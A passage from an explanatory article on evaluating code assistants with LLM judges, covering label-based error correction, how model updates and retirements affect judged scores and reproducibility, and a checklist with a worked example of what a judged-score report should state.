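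A developer with very few labels can't measure an assistant's performance precisely, with or without a judge. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 labels to calculate corrected results, but more are better. If 60% of an assistant's programs work, an estimate from 15 labels alone has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points.

### Judges that change or disappear

Each of these corrections applies only to one version of a judge with one prompt. Suppose a provider updates the model and f falls from 0.5 to 0.3. If an assistant's real pass rate stays at 60%, its judged pass rate would still drop from 74% to 66%.

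A model update can greatly change results. *Evaluating Diverse Large Language Models for Automatic and General Bug Reproduction* (2023) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT wrote tests to reproduce reported bugs. With the same prompt, the March 2023 version reproduced 164 bugs and the June version only 72. After the researchers moved the examples to another part of the prompt and stressed what kind of test they wanted, the June version did about as well as the March one. The update had made the old prompt unsuitable, but someone looking only at the two totals would have concluded that the model had become much worse.

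Many researchers don't report which model version they used. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies* (Angermeir, Amougou et al., 2025) examined 85 papers from two 2024 conferences. Eight gave no model name more specific than something like "ChatGPT", only 29 gave the temperature, and 50 gave the prompts. Eighteen used OpenAI models and came with code and data that looked complete, but for ten of those, even the code didn't specify an exact version.

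The researchers managed to rerun five of the 18 studies but couldn't fully reproduce any of them. One had reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of a set of Python programs correctly into other languages. In 15 reruns, the success rate never went above 56%. The original study didn't specify which version of GPT-4 it used, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose one, and nobody can tell how much of the difference this explains. Most of these studies used models for programming tasks rather than as judges, but a judge's scores depend on the model's version in the same way. A 2025 review of 640 papers, *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, also found persistent problems with version reporting.

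Even a precise version number is of limited use once the provider has switched the model off. OpenAI's *Deprecations* and a November 2026 update of the same page give these shutdown dates for models that researchers have used as judges:

| Model version | Shutdown date |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, March 2023 (`gpt-3.5-turbo-0301`) | 13 September 2024 |
| ChatGPT, June 2023 (`gpt-3.5-turbo-0613`) | 13 September 2024 |
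| GPT-4, March 2023 (`gpt-4-0314`) | 26 March 2026 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 (`gpt-4-0613`) | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 (`gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09`) | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 (`gpt-5-2025-08-07`) | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-4o, August and November 2024 | 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | 14 January 2027 |

Hugging Face didn't name the versions of GPT-4 and ChatGPT that graded StarChat in May 2023, but they were almost certainly the March versions, because OpenAI released the June ones later. OpenAI's standard service no longer offers either March version, so outside researchers can't repeat that evaluation with the original judges. The same is true of the MT-Bench verdicts that Zheng and colleagues got from the March version of GPT-4.

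OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, though it gave only three for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. A developer can use the notice period to have the old and new judges grade the same answers. Running the new judge on the programs that are already labelled gives its a and f without any new human labelling. An open model avoids the problem of retirement because the developer can keep a copy.

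### What a report of a judged score should state

Readers need enough information to tell what the judge measured, how often it was wrong and how precise the result is. Fiedler's checklist asks for the judge's error rates, the source of the labels and confidence intervals, along with an explanation of which kinds of uncertainty the intervals include. He and colleagues, who studied human ratings of code summaries and commit messages, recommend reporting how well people agree with each other next to how well the judge agrees with them. The right-hand column continues the invented example of 1,100 programs:

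| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| What the score means | Share of Python programs that do what the task asks, with one program per task. Readability doesn't count. |
| The judge | Exact model version, dates of use, temperature and full prompt |
| What the judge saw | The task and one program, without a reference solution. The judge ran no code. |
| Missing verdicts | 12 replies had no readable verdict. The judge graded those programs again. |
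| Trusted labels | 100 of this assistant's programs, picked at random. Two programmers checked each one and agreed on 94. A third settled the rest. |
| The judge's errors | Accepted 54 of 60 working programs and 20 of 40 faulty ones |
| Raw result | 76% of the 1,000 programs without labels |
| Corrected result | 61% with PPI++, with a 95% interval from 52% to 70% |
| What the interval covers | The choice of programs and labels, but not changes in the verdicts if the judge runs again |
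| Available files | All programs, labels and complete judge replies |

For pairwise comparisons, developers should also report whether the judge saw each pair in both orders and how they counted ties and changed verdicts. To compare two assistants, they should report error rates for each and a confidence interval for the difference between them. If both assistants answered the same tasks, the calculation should pair their answers by task, because a hard task tends to lower both scores.

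If the judge's a − f is close to zero, or differs a lot between the assistants, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than choosing the correction with the most favourable result. For example, if the corrected difference between two versions of an assistant is 4 points with an interval from −6 to +14, the developer should report that the evaluation couldn't determine which version is better.
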